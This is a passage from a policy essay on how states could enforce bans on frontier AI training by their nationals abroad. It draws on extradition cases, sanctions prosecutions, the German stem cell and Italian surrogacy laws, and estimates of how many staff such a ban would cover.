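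Searching a foreign computer over the internet causes similar trouble. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service charged one of the FBI agents with hacking. An investigator who hacked into a foreign data centre to measure a training run could face the same charge.

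### Extradition, step by step

Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect by one state to another, usually under a treaty. In a training case, an engineer's home state would probably have its best chance of extraditing her when she left the host state to visit a country that cooperates with her own.

The case of Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot, shows how a state can charge someone over unlicensed activity abroad. The United States accuses him of helping to train Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2009 and 2012. US arms law requires a licence to give foreigners military training, even outside the United States, and an arms embargo covers China. Duggan, who denies wrongdoing, faces two charges under that law and two of conspiracy, one of them to launder money. Three of the four charges carry up to 20 years in prison each.

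Duggan moved to Australia in 2002 and became a citizen, then lived in China for most of the following decade. Australian police arrested him in October 2022, shortly after he returned to Australia, according to The Star's *Former US Marine pilot loses appeal against extradition from Australia* (2026). The dates in the table come from the judgment in *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia* (Stellios, 2026) and later press reports.

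| Step | What happens | Duggan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Prosecutors charge the suspect in the state that wants him | 2017, in an indictment that stayed secret until after his arrest |
| Arrest | A judge in the other state issues a warrant, and police hold the suspect | The US asked on 31 August 2022, and police arrested him on 21 October |
| Formal request | The first state asks for surrender | 9 December 2022 |
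| Court hearing | A judge decides whether he is eligible for surrender, but not whether he is guilty | Eligible, 24 May 2024 |
| Government decision | A minister decides whether to surrender him | Approved, 19 December 2024 |
| Further challenges | The suspect contests the decisions in court | Dismissed 16 April 2026, but a new case began in December |

On 4 December 2026 officials took Duggan from prison to Sydney airport, but a last-minute court action stopped his removal. His lawyers argue that Australia missed a 60-day legal deadline for removing him, according to Noovo Info's *L’Australie bloque l’extradition d’un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026). He is back in prison, and a judge has forbidden the government to surrender him before 5 p.m. on 11 December, when the court is due to consider the case.

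Duggan has spent more than four years in custody without a trial, even though the country holding him is a close American ally whose government agreed to extradite him. Extradition this slow could not stop a three-month training run unless the run would fail without the engineer facing extradition.

### What double criminality requires

At the court hearing, the judge usually asks whether the conduct would be a crime in both countries. The names of the offences don't have to match. Under the treaty between Australia and the United States, the offence must be punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries. The treaty also requires judges to ignore elements such as the use of interstate commerce, which American statutes include only to give federal courts jurisdiction.

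Duggan's main argument was that the Australian offences the United States relied on took effect in 2018, at least five years after the alleged training. Stellios rejected it because, under Australian law, the test is whether the conduct would have been a crime there when the extradition request arrived. On the same reasoning, Australia could ban unlicensed AI training in 2030 and then surrender an engineer for a 2028 training run, as long as the run was already a crime in the requesting country.

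Not every country uses that date. When Spain sought the extradition of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet from Britain, the House of Lords held in 1999 that the conduct must have been a crime in Britain when it took place. This excluded most of the torture charges, because torture abroad had become a British offence only in 1988. A training treaty should specify the date. Otherwise, engineers in a country that joined late could argue that they cannot be extradited for earlier runs.

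Under the extradition treaty between Australia and the United States, the requested country may also refuse to extradite someone for an offence committed outside the requesting country if its own law does not punish such conduct abroad. Officials advised Australia's attorney-general that three of Duggan's alleged offences took place entirely outside the United States, but that this ground for refusal did not apply because the matching Australian offences cover Australian citizens abroad.

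A country with a purely territorial training ban would therefore be a poor partner in enforcing other countries' bans. ControlAI's superintelligence bill, for example, exempts work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. If Britain passed it and another country requested an engineer's extradition over a training run in the Gulf, a British court might find no matching crime in British law. A clause covering British nationals' work abroad would help with extraditing foreign suspects in Britain as well as British ones.

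Prosecutors can sometimes seek extradition from a country without a matching law by charging a different crime. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. The case arose from American sanctions on Iran that Canada did not share, but the charge was that she had lied to a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. In 2020 a Canadian judge held that this would be fraud in Canada too. A developer who lied to a bank or chip supplier about an unlicensed run might likewise face extradition for fraud, even from a country with no training law.

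That case also shows that a country can come under pressure for cooperating. China detained two Canadians within days of Meng's arrest and released them in 2021, when the United States settled her case and she flew home. A powerful host state might put similar pressure on any country that arrested one of its AI engineers.

### Why the host would refuse, and what a treaty could change

If a host state permits frontier training, its own law would normally bar it from extraditing the engineer, because the engineer has committed no crime there. Its government would not be keen to help anyway. Some states also have no extradition treaty with each other. The United States, for example, has none with China, Russia, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

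Many states also refuse to extradite their own citizens. Brazil's constitution bars the extradition of anyone born Brazilian, and Germany extradites its citizens only to other EU countries and international courts. China and Russia have similar rules, while Australia, Britain and the United States extradite their citizens. The Brazilian engineer in the earlier example, who restarted the run from Seattle, would therefore be safe from extradition once she was back in São Paulo, even if Brazil later joined the agreement.

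The agreement could solve most of these problems among its members by copying the extradition rules in the UN Torture Convention. That convention adds torture to every existing extradition treaty between its parties, and lets parties without such a treaty use the convention itself as the legal basis. It also requires them to treat the offence as if it had happened in the territory of each state that must claim jurisdiction over it, including the suspect's own state. This would solve the problem of offences committed elsewhere.

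A party that does not extradite a suspect must refer the case to its own prosecutors. Brazil could then keep its constitutional rule but would have to consider trying the engineer itself. Governments sometimes take such duties lightly. A prosecutor in São Paulo would also need evidence from Seattle, so the agreement should require members to share evidence.

None of this would oblige the host to do anything. But an engineer who worked there would have to avoid every member state, even to change planes. That would be a considerable sacrifice if the members included most of the countries where her family lived and her field held its conferences.

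### Bobby Fischer and the limits of a passport

Bobby Fischer, the American former world chess champion, openly broke US sanctions and never stood trial. In 1992 he agreed to play Boris Spassky in Yugoslavia for a prize fund of $5 million. President George H. W. Bush had barred Americans from carrying out contracts that supported commercial projects there. The Treasury warned Fischer in writing that playing would be a crime, and he spat on the letter at a press conference. He won about $3.3 million, and in December a federal grand jury indicted him for an offence punishable by up to ten years in prison.

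Fischer then lived abroad for twelve years, in Hungary, the Philippines and Japan among other places. The United States renewed his passport in 1997 despite an outstanding warrant for his arrest. It revoked the passport in late 2003, and in July 2004 Japanese officials stopped him at Tokyo's Narita airport as he tried to fly to Manila.

Japan detained Bobby Fischer for travelling on an invalid passport, so the United States did not have to show that playing the chess match was also a crime in Japan. He spent about eight months in custody while fighting deportation. Then Iceland, where he had won the world title in 1972, made him a citizen, and Japan let him go there. Iceland does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Fischer died in Reykjavik in January 2008 with the charge still pending.

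Revoking Fischer's passport came much closer to bringing him to court than indicting him had. It failed because Iceland gave him a new one, and a state that wanted AI engineers would probably do so faster. Revocation can also strand people beyond the state's reach. The United States cancelled the passport of Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret intelligence files, as he was leaving Hong Kong in 2013. He got stuck in Moscow, and Russia eventually gave him citizenship. An engineer who lost her passport in the host state could keep training models there, so her government should at least offer her a document valid for the journey home.

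### Virgil Griffith and arrest on return

Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency programmer who lived in Singapore, went to prison for giving technical advice in North Korea. The State Department had refused him permission to travel there, according to UPI (2022), but he went anyway and spoke at a conference in Pyongyang in April 2019. US law forbids Americans to export any "good, service or technology" to North Korea without a Treasury licence, as Willkie's *US citizen sentenced to more than 5 years in prison* (2022) explains. Griffith's advice, which included ways to use cryptocurrency to evade sanctions, counted as a service.

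The FBI had no access to Pyongyang, but Griffith spoke to agents after the trip and let them search his phone. They arrested him at Los Angeles airport in November 2019. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2021, and in April 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*. DL News' *Ethereum dev who gave lecture on crypto in North Korea released* reports that he left prison in April 2025 on conditions that included limits on his work.

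American prosecutors also charged two Europeans, Alejandro Cao de Benos and Christopher Emms, with taking part in the same scheme. Both were still at large when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in April 2022. The trip was a crime for Griffith because of his nationality, but he went to prison because he chose to fly to Los Angeles, where U.S. authorities could arrest him.

Griffith's case is the closest of the three to that of an engineer who advises a foreign laboratory. His guilty plea weakens it as authority, because no jury had to decide whether a conference talk was a service. His lawyers had argued that the talk contained only general information already public. The model clause set out earlier exempts publishing and general teaching, so an engineer could lecture on training methods in the host state but would commit an offence by staying on to fix a particular run.

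### What a court can do while the engineer is away

A state can use some measures without catching anyone. For example, a US court can order an American abroad to testify or produce documents, as in *Blackmer*, and can now fine them up to $100,000 for ignoring the order.

Prosecutors can also ask a court to confiscate the proceeds of a crime while the owner stays abroad. Under a US federal statute, the judge may refuse to hear the owner's objections if she is deliberately avoiding the criminal case. An engineer with a house in California and shares in her former employer would have a lot to lose, unless she had sold both before leaving. The host state's courts are unlikely to collect a foreign fine or confiscate her salary.

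American prosecutors cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, but some countries, including France and Italy, can convict people in their absence. Such a conviction might discourage a foreign employer or bank from dealing with the convicted person. Other countries often insist on a new trial before extraditing someone convicted in their absence.

### What evidence could a home state collect?

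A home state could probably detect a large training run abroad, but it would have much more trouble proving how big the run was and what each person did. Scher and colleagues propose that coalition members look for chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers, among other methods. Inspections need the host state's consent, but most of the other methods can work at least partly without it.

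| Source | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and dealers | How many chips a buyer ordered, and for which address | Smuggled or resold chips, and chips made in the host state |
| Satellites | Construction, cooling equipment and power lines | What the chips are computing |
| Cloud companies with business at home | The customer, the number of chips and the hours used | Runs on the host's own machines |
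| Banks | Payments for chips, electricity and staff | Payments in local currency between local banks |
| The parent company's accounts and emails | Who approved the run and what it cost | Decisions made by the subsidiary alone |
| Travel records | Which engineers went, and when | What they did there, and anyone who worked remotely |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose and size of the run, and who did what | Anything they are too frightened to report |

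Large training runs are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the 32,000 chips in a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for a small town. A three-month run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would need 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, so a government might never notice it in an ordinary office building.

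Billing records are better evidence of training than the existence of a data centre, because the same chips can be used to run existing models for customers. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. If a customer bought that many hours in three months, prosecutors would have a good estimate of the most computation it could have used for training. But the customer could say that it had spent half of the hours on smaller experiments, and the data centre's logs might be the only way to check.

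A 2018 US law requires American cloud companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. A developer could avoid this by renting from a local company. American investigators can also demand records from foreign banks that hold accounts at American banks, and most international banks need such accounts to make payments in dollars. The host country may forbid local firms to cooperate with either kind of demand.

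Investigators sometimes get the best evidence by accident. According to Noovo Info, Duggan came to their attention through emails to Su Bin, a Chinese recruiter convicted in the United States in 2016 of hacking American defence contractors. An inquiry into chip smuggling might similarly turn up messages from an engineer at an unlicensed laboratory.

Whistleblowers could provide evidence that records can't, such as whether an engineer knew that the training run had no licence. In large cases, the United States already pays people who report securities and sanctions violations between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. A training law could offer the same, but a fixed reward would be better when there is no company to fine. The law would also need to offer witnesses a visa, because the host state might treat what they revealed as a state secret and imprison them.

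If the host state is hostile, most details of the training would stay hidden. The government could run the project itself, pay staff through local banks, keep the logs secret and refuse every request for legal help. Intelligence agencies might still learn a lot, but they are often reluctant to reveal their sources in open court. Their information would be more useful for decisions that need less proof, such as cutting a laboratory off from American chips.

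Congress could make individual cases easier to prove by requiring Americans to report any job at a foreign laboratory that has more than a certain number of chips. If an engineer failed to report her job, prosecutors could then convict her by proving that she worked there, without showing what she had trained. Many people who had done nothing dangerous would have to report, so the form should be short and the penalty for filing it late should be small.

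### Companies that need the home market, and engineers who never return

A government can punish a large company without entering the host state. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. American prosecutors had jurisdiction because the payments were in dollars and had passed through New York. Refusing to settle would have endangered the bank's access to dollars, which it needed far more than it needed those customers.

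Cutting off a company's suppliers can work even faster. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over exports to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped because it could not get American components. It then agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. ZTE was a foreign company in its own country, so the same pressure might reach a foreign developer that a ban on nationals would not cover.

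Cutting off a developer's supplies is one of the few methods that could interrupt a training run. If the developer needed replacement chips, software updates or an American cloud service, its suppliers could stop serving it as soon as they received an official order. But a developer with spare parts and a finished data centre might complete a three-month run before the shortage mattered, so the government would do better to act while the developer was still buying equipment.

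A parent company at home is even easier to pressure than ZTE was, but an engineer who has settled in the host state has much less to lose. She may have no property at home, and the host can give her a passport, a salary in local currency and a promise never to extradite her. Charging her still has some value, because an indictment filed within the time limit lets prosecutors wait years for a chance to arrest her, as Duggan's case shows. They should keep the indictment secret if they hope to arrest her when she travels, but a public one may do more to warn her colleagues.

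Threats of prosecution alone could persuade an engineer working abroad never to come home. A government could instead promise not to prosecute engineers who left an unlicensed laboratory by a fixed date and told investigators what they knew. Some people would escape punishment for training they had already done, but the laboratory would lose staff during the training run, and the government would gain witnesses it could not have obtained by extradition.

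## Do bans on nationals stop the activity or move it elsewhere?

A ban on nationals can remove a state's citizens from an activity without stopping it, because foreigners can carry on. Germany's stem cell law seems to have had roughly that effect. The effect in AI would depend largely on which countries stayed outside the agreement. On the assumptions set out below, an American ban would cover about half of an American developer's staff if they moved abroad, but almost nobody at a Chinese laboratory.

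### Germany: the risk of joining foreign research

Germany has banned the destruction of embryos to obtain stem cells since 1991, but at first it had no rule on importing cells obtained abroad. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, to support a project with imported cells. Two years later, parliament passed the Stem Cell Act as a compromise. It banned the import and use of embryonic stem cells, except for approved research on cells obtained before 1 January 2002. The cut-off date was meant to stop German demand from causing the destruction of more embryos in other countries. Anyone who used cells without approval faced up to three years in prison.

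The criminal provision did not mention work abroad. In Taupitz, in *The German Stem Cell Act*, a law professor's account of the dispute, the risk came from general rules in the German criminal code:

- A researcher in Germany could be liable for helping with an act abroad, even if the act was lawful there.
- If she divided the work closely with a foreign partner, a court could treat the partner's experiments as her own.
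- The code followed German public officials abroad, and this category included many university staff.

None of these rules depended on citizenship alone. A German who gave up her university post and moved to a foreign laboratory faced much less legal risk than one who advised the same laboratory from Bonn. Stafford reported in *Stem cell collaboration illegal* that leaving the country might be the only legal option for scientists who wanted to produce new cells. A training ban that worked this way would penalise engineers who stayed and spare those who emigrated, which is the opposite of what it needs to do.

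Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the use of cells outside Germany. The DFG commissioned an expert opinion to settle the matter, and The Scientist's *DFG seeks to clarify stem cell rules* reported its warning that researchers with professorships should be careful about working abroad.

In November 2006 the DFG complained that it knew of scientists who had avoided stem cell research or withdrawn from it. Few had applied for approval, and Germans were almost absent from the world's publications on it. Foreign groups had become wary of them. According to Taupitz, German researchers hardly ever managed to join international projects, and DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany* notes that few could use European Union funding for the work. The DFG wanted parliament to abolish the criminal offence.

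The DFG had an interest in looser rules, and fear of prosecution was only one reason scientists stayed away. The permitted cells were old and of poor quality, and many came with patent terms that gave foreign suppliers a share of the results. Some scientists may also have left Germany to do the work elsewhere. Stafford reported in *Stem cells trickle into Germany* that regulators had approved only five import applications since the law took effect in July 2002, which some people took as a sign that leading researchers were going abroad. It is hard to say how many would have stayed if the law had allowed foreign collaboration from the start.

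There is better evidence that the research continued without them. *Gesetzentwurf* (Röspel, Aigner and colleagues, 2008), the bill that amended the Act, states that laboratories around the world had established several hundred new stem cell lines since 2002. Taupitz doubts that German demand had much influence on how many embryos foreign researchers destroyed, because demand was global and a laboratory can multiply existing cells almost without limit.

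On 11 April 2008 parliament passed the bill by 346 votes to 228. The bill moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the offence of unapproved use to cells located in Germany. Röspel and colleagues explain that this removed liability for helping with research on cells abroad, taking part in it, or doing it there as a public official. But the bill did not change the older embryo law, so helping from Germany to destroy embryos in another country remained a crime.

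Parliament thus kept the cross-border rule for the act it considered most serious and dropped it for later use of the product. A training ban could make the same distinction by punishing engineers who help with an unlicensed run abroad but letting researchers study the resulting model once it is public. Otherwise, academics might avoid working with foreign colleagues for fear that one of them had used an unlicensed model.

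### Italy: a ban on surrogacy that follows citizens

Italy's surrogacy law is a true ban on nationals, but there is little evidence yet of its effect. Surrogacy had been a crime in Italy since 2004. A law that took effect on 3 December 2024 extended the offence to Italian citizens abroad, even where surrogacy is legal, according to the Consulate General of Italy in Los Angeles' *Surrogacy* page. The penalty is three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million, according to Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore's *Surrogacy as a universal crime*. The Week's *Italy passes strict ban on international surrogacy* reports that the law also covers Italians who work in foreign fertility clinics that arrange such pregnancies, who are the closest parallel to an engineer at a foreign AI laboratory.

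No conviction under Italy's extended surrogacy offence appears to have become public by December 2026. In November 2024 more than 50 couples were preparing legal challenges with the help of a civil rights group, according to ANSA's *Over 50 couples to appeal agst surrogacy universal crime* (2024). This suggests that people took the threat seriously, but it doesn't show how many changed their plans. JURIST's *Italy dispatch* (2026) describes a ruling that recognised three legal parents for a child born through surrogacy abroad, but that case concerned parenthood and was not a prosecution. Before the law, a common estimate was that about 250 Italian couples a year used surrogacy abroad. There is no reliable figure for the years since, so it is unclear whether the number has fallen or couples have become more discreet.

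The offence is hard to prove. In Adnkronos' *Gestazione per altri, La Torre*, the lawyer Cathy La Torre points out that if a man and a woman return with a baby from a country where surrogacy is legal, the birth certificate will not show how the child was born. Two fathers are much easier to identify, so the law may deter them more. Italian officials at least see a document when parents register the child, whereas an engineer returning from a foreign data centre has nothing to register unless the law requires her to report the job.

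The Italian law also shows why a ban on nationals can achieve its aim and still be a poor precedent for AI. BioNews' *Italy faces backlash over surrogacy and LGBTQ families* notes that many European countries neither legalise surrogacy nor prosecute citizens who go abroad for it, so foreign clinics have plenty of other clients. If the Italian government mainly wants Italians not to take part, it can count every couple who stays at home as a success. A government that fears an uncontrolled AI model gains much less when its own engineers stay at home, unless their absence makes the model less likely to be built.

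### Changing the passport or the parent company

An American engineer can escape a ban on nationals by giving up her citizenship before she joins the project. She has to renounce in person before a US consular officer abroad, and without a second citizenship she would become stateless. If she is worth $2 million or more, US tax law generally treats her as having sold her assets the day before she renounces. She would owe about $3.8 million on $20 million of unrealised gains in her employer's shares, assuming a 20 per cent rate and an exemption of $900,000.

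That would deter some engineers, but a laboratory that badly wanted one could pay the bill. The right to live in the United States is harder to replace. Since 1996 American law has barred people who renounced their citizenship to avoid tax from returning, although officials have almost never enforced it. A similar rule for people who renounced to join an unlicensed project would be easy to adopt and might make some of them reconsider, provided the government enforced it.

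Chinese citizens who settle abroad automatically lose their citizenship when they acquire another. If China joined the agreement, a Chinese engineer settled in the Gulf could therefore escape China's ban by accepting local citizenship.

Companies can change nationality more easily than people can, with some paperwork and a shareholder vote. If an American company moves under a new foreign parent but its former shareholders still own at least 80 per cent of the group, the American tax authorities usually treat the new parent as American. Groups that do substantial business in the new country are exempt. A training ban could copy the ownership test but should leave out the exemption, because a developer that moved its data centres to a non-member state would probably qualify for it.

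The ownership test would not cover a group of founders who resigned and started a new company abroad with foreign money. The ban's reach would then depend on the citizenship of the founders and their staff.

Selling the project has a similar result. The parent is no longer responsible for the subsidiary, but any Americans who stay with the buyer still commit an offence if they keep training the model. The buyer gets the chips, the code and the partly trained model, but must replace the staff it cannot lawfully keep. How much this hinders the project depends on the quality of the documentation and how close the run is to completion.

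### China's pursuit of Manus after it left

Moving abroad did not protect the AI company Manus from the Chinese government. Manus released an AI agent from China in March 2025, then moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer and laid off most of its remaining Chinese staff. In December Meta announced it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 it would review the deal, and in March the authorities reportedly stopped two founders from leaving China. In late April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

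China did this under its rules on foreign investment and did not have to prosecute anyone for working in Singapore. It had leverage over both sides of the deal because its police could reach the founders and Meta earned around a tenth of its revenue from advertisers based in China. If the founders had stayed in Singapore and sold to a company with no Chinese business, the order would have been much harder to enforce.

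The case is only a partial guide to a training ban. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, so China was not trying to stop a frontier training run. The order also came about four months after Meta announced the purchase, and a training run could have finished by then. Even if a government orders a buyer to return shares, the buyer's engineers will still remember what they have learned.

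The Manus case may also have encouraged other founders to leave China earlier. Beijing has less leverage over a start-up that incorporates in Singapore from the beginning and whose founders avoid travelling to China. A member state that pursued its own emigrant companies as aggressively might also drive founders to leave earlier, particularly if it announced the policy before passing the law.

### Where leading AI researchers come from and where they work

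The best-known figures on leading AI researchers are several years old. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. About 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked at American institutions and 28 per cent at Chinese ones. Among those working in the United States, 38 per cent had a first degree from China and 37 per cent from an American university.

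In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at American universities or companies. That is encouraging for a government that fears a sudden exodus, but none of these researchers had faced a ban on their work.

These figures are a rough guide to whom a ban would cover. Researchers with a first degree from Beijing are not necessarily Chinese citizens, and some have become American. Conference authors also differ from the staff of a frontier laboratory, many of whom publish nothing. Developers know their employees' citizenship from visa and payroll records, so a government drafting a ban could ask them for totals to replace the guesses that follow.

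### How many of 500 people would a ban cover?

Suppose an American developer moves a 500-person training team to a non-member state. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The team has 185 Americans and 190 Chinese citizens, in line with MacroPolo's shares for American institutions.
- The other 125 are 50 citizens of Britain or EU countries, 25 Indians, 15 Canadians and 35 people from elsewhere. This split is a guess.
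- Each person has one citizenship.
- One in five of the non-Americans in each group is a US permanent resident, which is also a guess. Only the United States covers its permanent residents.

For comparison, the last column shows an invented Chinese laboratory with 480 Chinese citizens, 10 Americans and 10 people from countries that never join. None of them is a US permanent resident.

| States that bind their nationals | American team, citizens only | American team, with US permanent residents | Chinese laboratory |
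|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 185 (37%) | 248 (50%) | 10 (2%) |
| United States, Canada, Britain and the EU | 250 (50%) | 300 (60%) | 10 (2%) |
| The same states and India | 275 (55%) | 320 (64%) | 10 (2%) |
| The same states, India and China | 465 (93%) | 472 (94%) | 490 (98%) |

In the table, China's membership matters more than that of Canada, Britain, the EU and India combined. Adding those four to an American ban covers 72 more people on the American team. Adding China after that covers another 152, along with nearly everyone at the Chinese laboratory.

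The American figure depends heavily on how many team members are permanent residents. If half of the non-Americans had green cards, the United States alone would cover nearly 70 per cent of the team. But a permanent resident who settles abroad eventually loses that status, so the share would fall back towards 37 per cent if the team stayed abroad.

American law can cover all 500 engineers while they work in California, whatever their nationality, so nationality matters only once they leave. Even if half the staff are free to go, a developer that moves has to persuade them to live in the host state, and it will lose some who refuse.

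A headcount also gives everyone equal weight. An American ban could do more damage than the 50 per cent figure implies if the 20 people who know how to keep a very large training run stable are mostly American, and would do less if they are mostly among the Chinese and Indian engineers.

#### Could the developer hire around the ban?

The developer could try to rebuild its team from people whom no member state's ban covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands to tens of thousands of capable researchers worldwide. Within that range, 10,000 is a middle figure and 2,000 a low one. If these researchers' citizenship follows MacroPolo's worldwide shares, about 12 per cent of them are European or Canadian.

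An agreement among the United States, Canada, Britain and the EU would then leave about 70 per cent of these people free to take part. The developer needs 500 people, which is one in fourteen of the 7,000 left in the larger pool and more than one in three of those left in the smaller pool. If China also joined, about 2,300 people would remain in the larger pool and 460 in the smaller one, so the smaller pool would have fewer than the 500 needed.

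Many of the people who remain would be hard to hire. With China outside the agreement, most of them would be Chinese, and a large number already work for Chinese laboratories that would try hard to keep them, so a developer in the Gulf might have to pay a great deal to recruit them. If replacing 248 covered engineers cost an extra $1 million each per year, the total would be about $250 million a year, half the rough compute cost of the hypothetical run described earlier. A rich government or a large technology company could afford that, but a start-up would struggle to.

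### The case that the ban only helps non-members

Critics of a ban argue that it would stop careful developers while others carried on. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this argument against the Sanders bill in September 2026. Its president, Daniel Castro, said the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage", because China would not stop when the United States did. ITIF offered no supporting data, but the forecast is plausible. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The gap may well be smaller now.

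This objection is stronger against a ban on all training than against a clause on nationals abroad. If American developers have already stopped training at home, stopping them from training in Malaysia too does not help China any further. The clause could still help non-members if American engineers responded by emigrating for good. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty that Scher and colleagues describe, accepts that this is a serious danger. It thinks even a few relocated researchers could disproportionately help a project outside the agreement, because so few people can advance frontier AI.

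But the same scarcity is the main reason to think a ban would work. If a few people can make such a difference to a foreign project, keeping most of them away should slow it down. An opponent cannot easily argue both that losing any of these staff to a non-member would be disastrous and that the foreign project would do just as well without them. The ban's success depends on whether it keeps more engineers at home than it drives away permanently.

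#### What evidence is there on staff?

Employers behave as if a few people were very hard to replace. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was describing a competitor, and a company may pay that much for speed or prestige even if other people could do the work. Still, offers that large suggest that there are few substitutes.

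DeepSeek is evidence on the other side. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind the Chinese company's main papers had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek still built models close to the best American ones at the time. About a quarter of the researchers had spent time at American institutions, which probably helped, but a ban on US nationals would have covered few if any of them.

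After the October 2022 chip rule, companies moved many Americans off restricted work, which suggests that most covered people and their employers will obey such a ban. These moves do not show how much the Chinese factories lost. A useful study would compare how long it took projects that lost covered staff, and similar projects that did not, to reach the same result.

Scarce staff will also matter less, and chips more, if AI agents do more of the engineering.

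#### What about capital and chips?

Capital is the weakest of the three constraints. An American ban on funding could cut off most of the venture funds that normally back AI start-ups, which a young company might not survive. But government funds in the Gulf already invest in AI and could pay for a training run costing several hundred million dollars without foreign partners. The ban would therefore be most effective against private projects in countries without such funds.

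Chips are much harder to replace. The MIRI team argues that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for any other country to produce the most advanced AI chips. The team also expects the chips already outside the coalition to become less useful as they wear out and become obsolete. Neither point helps much if China stays out of the coalition, since it makes its own chips, though less advanced ones. Even if the existing chips will be obsolete in five years, there may be enough of them for several dangerous training runs before then.

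A ban on nationals adds most where a project has some chips but not enough, because engineers who use hardware efficiently can partly make up for the shortage. The MIRI team's post describes "do-not-assist" duties in the draft treaty meant to withhold such help. They would make it unlawful for the parties' people and organisations to fund, supervise, teach or equip banned research anywhere. These duties go further than the draft's general duty to prevent superintelligence, which does not clearly cover nationals abroad, but they apply only to banned research, not to every training run above the threshold.

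The team also proposes paying former AI developers to work on safer research. People who obeyed the ban would then give up less, and a foreign laboratory would have to offer more to recruit them. Paying all 248 covered members of the invented team $1 million a year would cost $248 million, about the same as the $250 million the developer might spend on replacing them. That would be cheap for a government that believed the run was dangerous, and unlike an indictment, the payments could take effect before anyone left the country.
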